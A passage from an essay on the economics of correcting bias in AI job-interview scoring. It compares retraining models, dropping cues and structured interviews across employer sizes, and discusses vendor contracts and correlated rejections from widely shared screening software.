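| 200 applicants, drop the cue | $1,950 | $1,000 | $5,000 | 2 | $3,975 |
| 200 applicants, structured interviews | $1,000 | $4,800 | $500 | 1 | $6,300 |
| 200,000 applicants, retrain the model | $27,000 | $33,000 | $60,000 | 2,000 | $60 |
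| 200,000 applicants, drop the cue | $9,000 | $1,000 | $60,000 | 2,000 | $35 |
| 200,000 applicants, structured interviews | $50,000 | $240,000 | $500,000 | 1,000 | $790 |

Per rejection avoided, retraining costs the large employer about one-thirteenth as much as improving its interviews, but it costs the small employer more than three times as much. At the small employer's prices, the two methods would cost the same with about 1,500 applicants a year. Mullainathan's claim is mostly about scale, and he was writing about a program that had affected roughly a hundred million people.

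Small employers can reduce their costs by sharing them. If a vendor retrains its model once and spreads the $33,000 over 100 customers, the cost per rejection avoided falls from $21,500 to $5,165, slightly less than for structured interviews. Small employers can also share the testing. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes a method in which separate organisations, each with too few test cases for a precise result, exchange summary figures and estimate a model's bias together.

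The large employer's advantage shrinks if an update undoes the correction after three months and nobody notices. Retraining then prevents only 500 unfair rejections, at $240 each, which is still well below $790.

A loss of accuracy could cost much more. HireVue's developers found that shrinking group differences during training made their model somewhat less accurate. Suppose that the correlation between score and job performance falls from 0.24 to 0.22, and that the employer hires from the top 30 per cent, whose average score is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. A common rule of thumb values one standard deviation of performance at 40 per cent of salary, or $16,000 on a salary of $40,000. The yearly loss per hire is then

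(0.24 − 0.22) × 1.16 × $16,000 ≈ $370.

With 5,000 hires, that comes to about $1.85 million, or another $925 for each unfair rejection avoided. Retraining is then no longer cheaper than structured interviews. Some of the loss may not be real, because if supervisors' ratings have the same bias as the old scores, a fairer model will seem to predict performance less well even when it chooses equally good people.

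### When the employer does not control the model

The table assumes that someone can make the correction. Most employers rent their interview software and can't see how it works, let alone retrain it. They can test it with altered recordings. Before they sign, they can also ask for advance notice of updates, access to the old version and the right to switch off a cue. A large customer has a reasonable chance of getting these terms. A company with 200 applicants a year probably has to accept the standard contract, so it may have to use the product as it is or do without it.

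A widely used product also repeats its mistakes across employers. Suppose a candidate applies to five employers, each with a 20 per cent chance of rejecting them unfairly. If the employers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five reject the candidate unfairly is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent. If all five use the same model and it gives the same result each time, the chance is 20 per cent. The average number of unfair rejections is the same in both cases, but in the second they fall on fewer people, who are rejected by all five employers. Gao and colleagues describe Workday's screening software as used by virtually all Fortune 500 companies, and report that in June 2026 a federal judge ruled that Workday must face class-action claims of discrimination.

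A correction has the same reach. One complaint, if the vendor takes it seriously, can lead to a change at every customer, whereas a lawsuit against one biased manager does nothing about the others. But somebody has to find the fault first, and that is hard because a candidate rejected by five employers has no easy way to learn that the same model scored all five interviews, and each employer sees only one rejection.

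A more basic objection is that closing a gap between groups doesn't make a cue worth scoring. A vendor could adjust its eye-contact scores until men and women had the same average, and the scores would still not predict who could do the job. The formula doesn't count candidates rejected at random because of a meaningless cue, so it can make an expensive repair look like good value.

Dropping a meaningless cue may even pay for itself. Suppose a transcript score correlates 0.24 with performance, and the vendor gives equal weight to an eye-contact score that is unrelated to either. The combined score then correlates only 0.24 / √2, or about 0.17, with performance. On the same assumptions as before, removing eye contact would be worth around $1,300 per hire each year, before counting any unfair rejections. An employer has a reason to pay for repairing a cue if there is good evidence that it matters,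 such as clear speech for a call-centre job. Otherwise, the cheapest correction is usually to stop scoring it.
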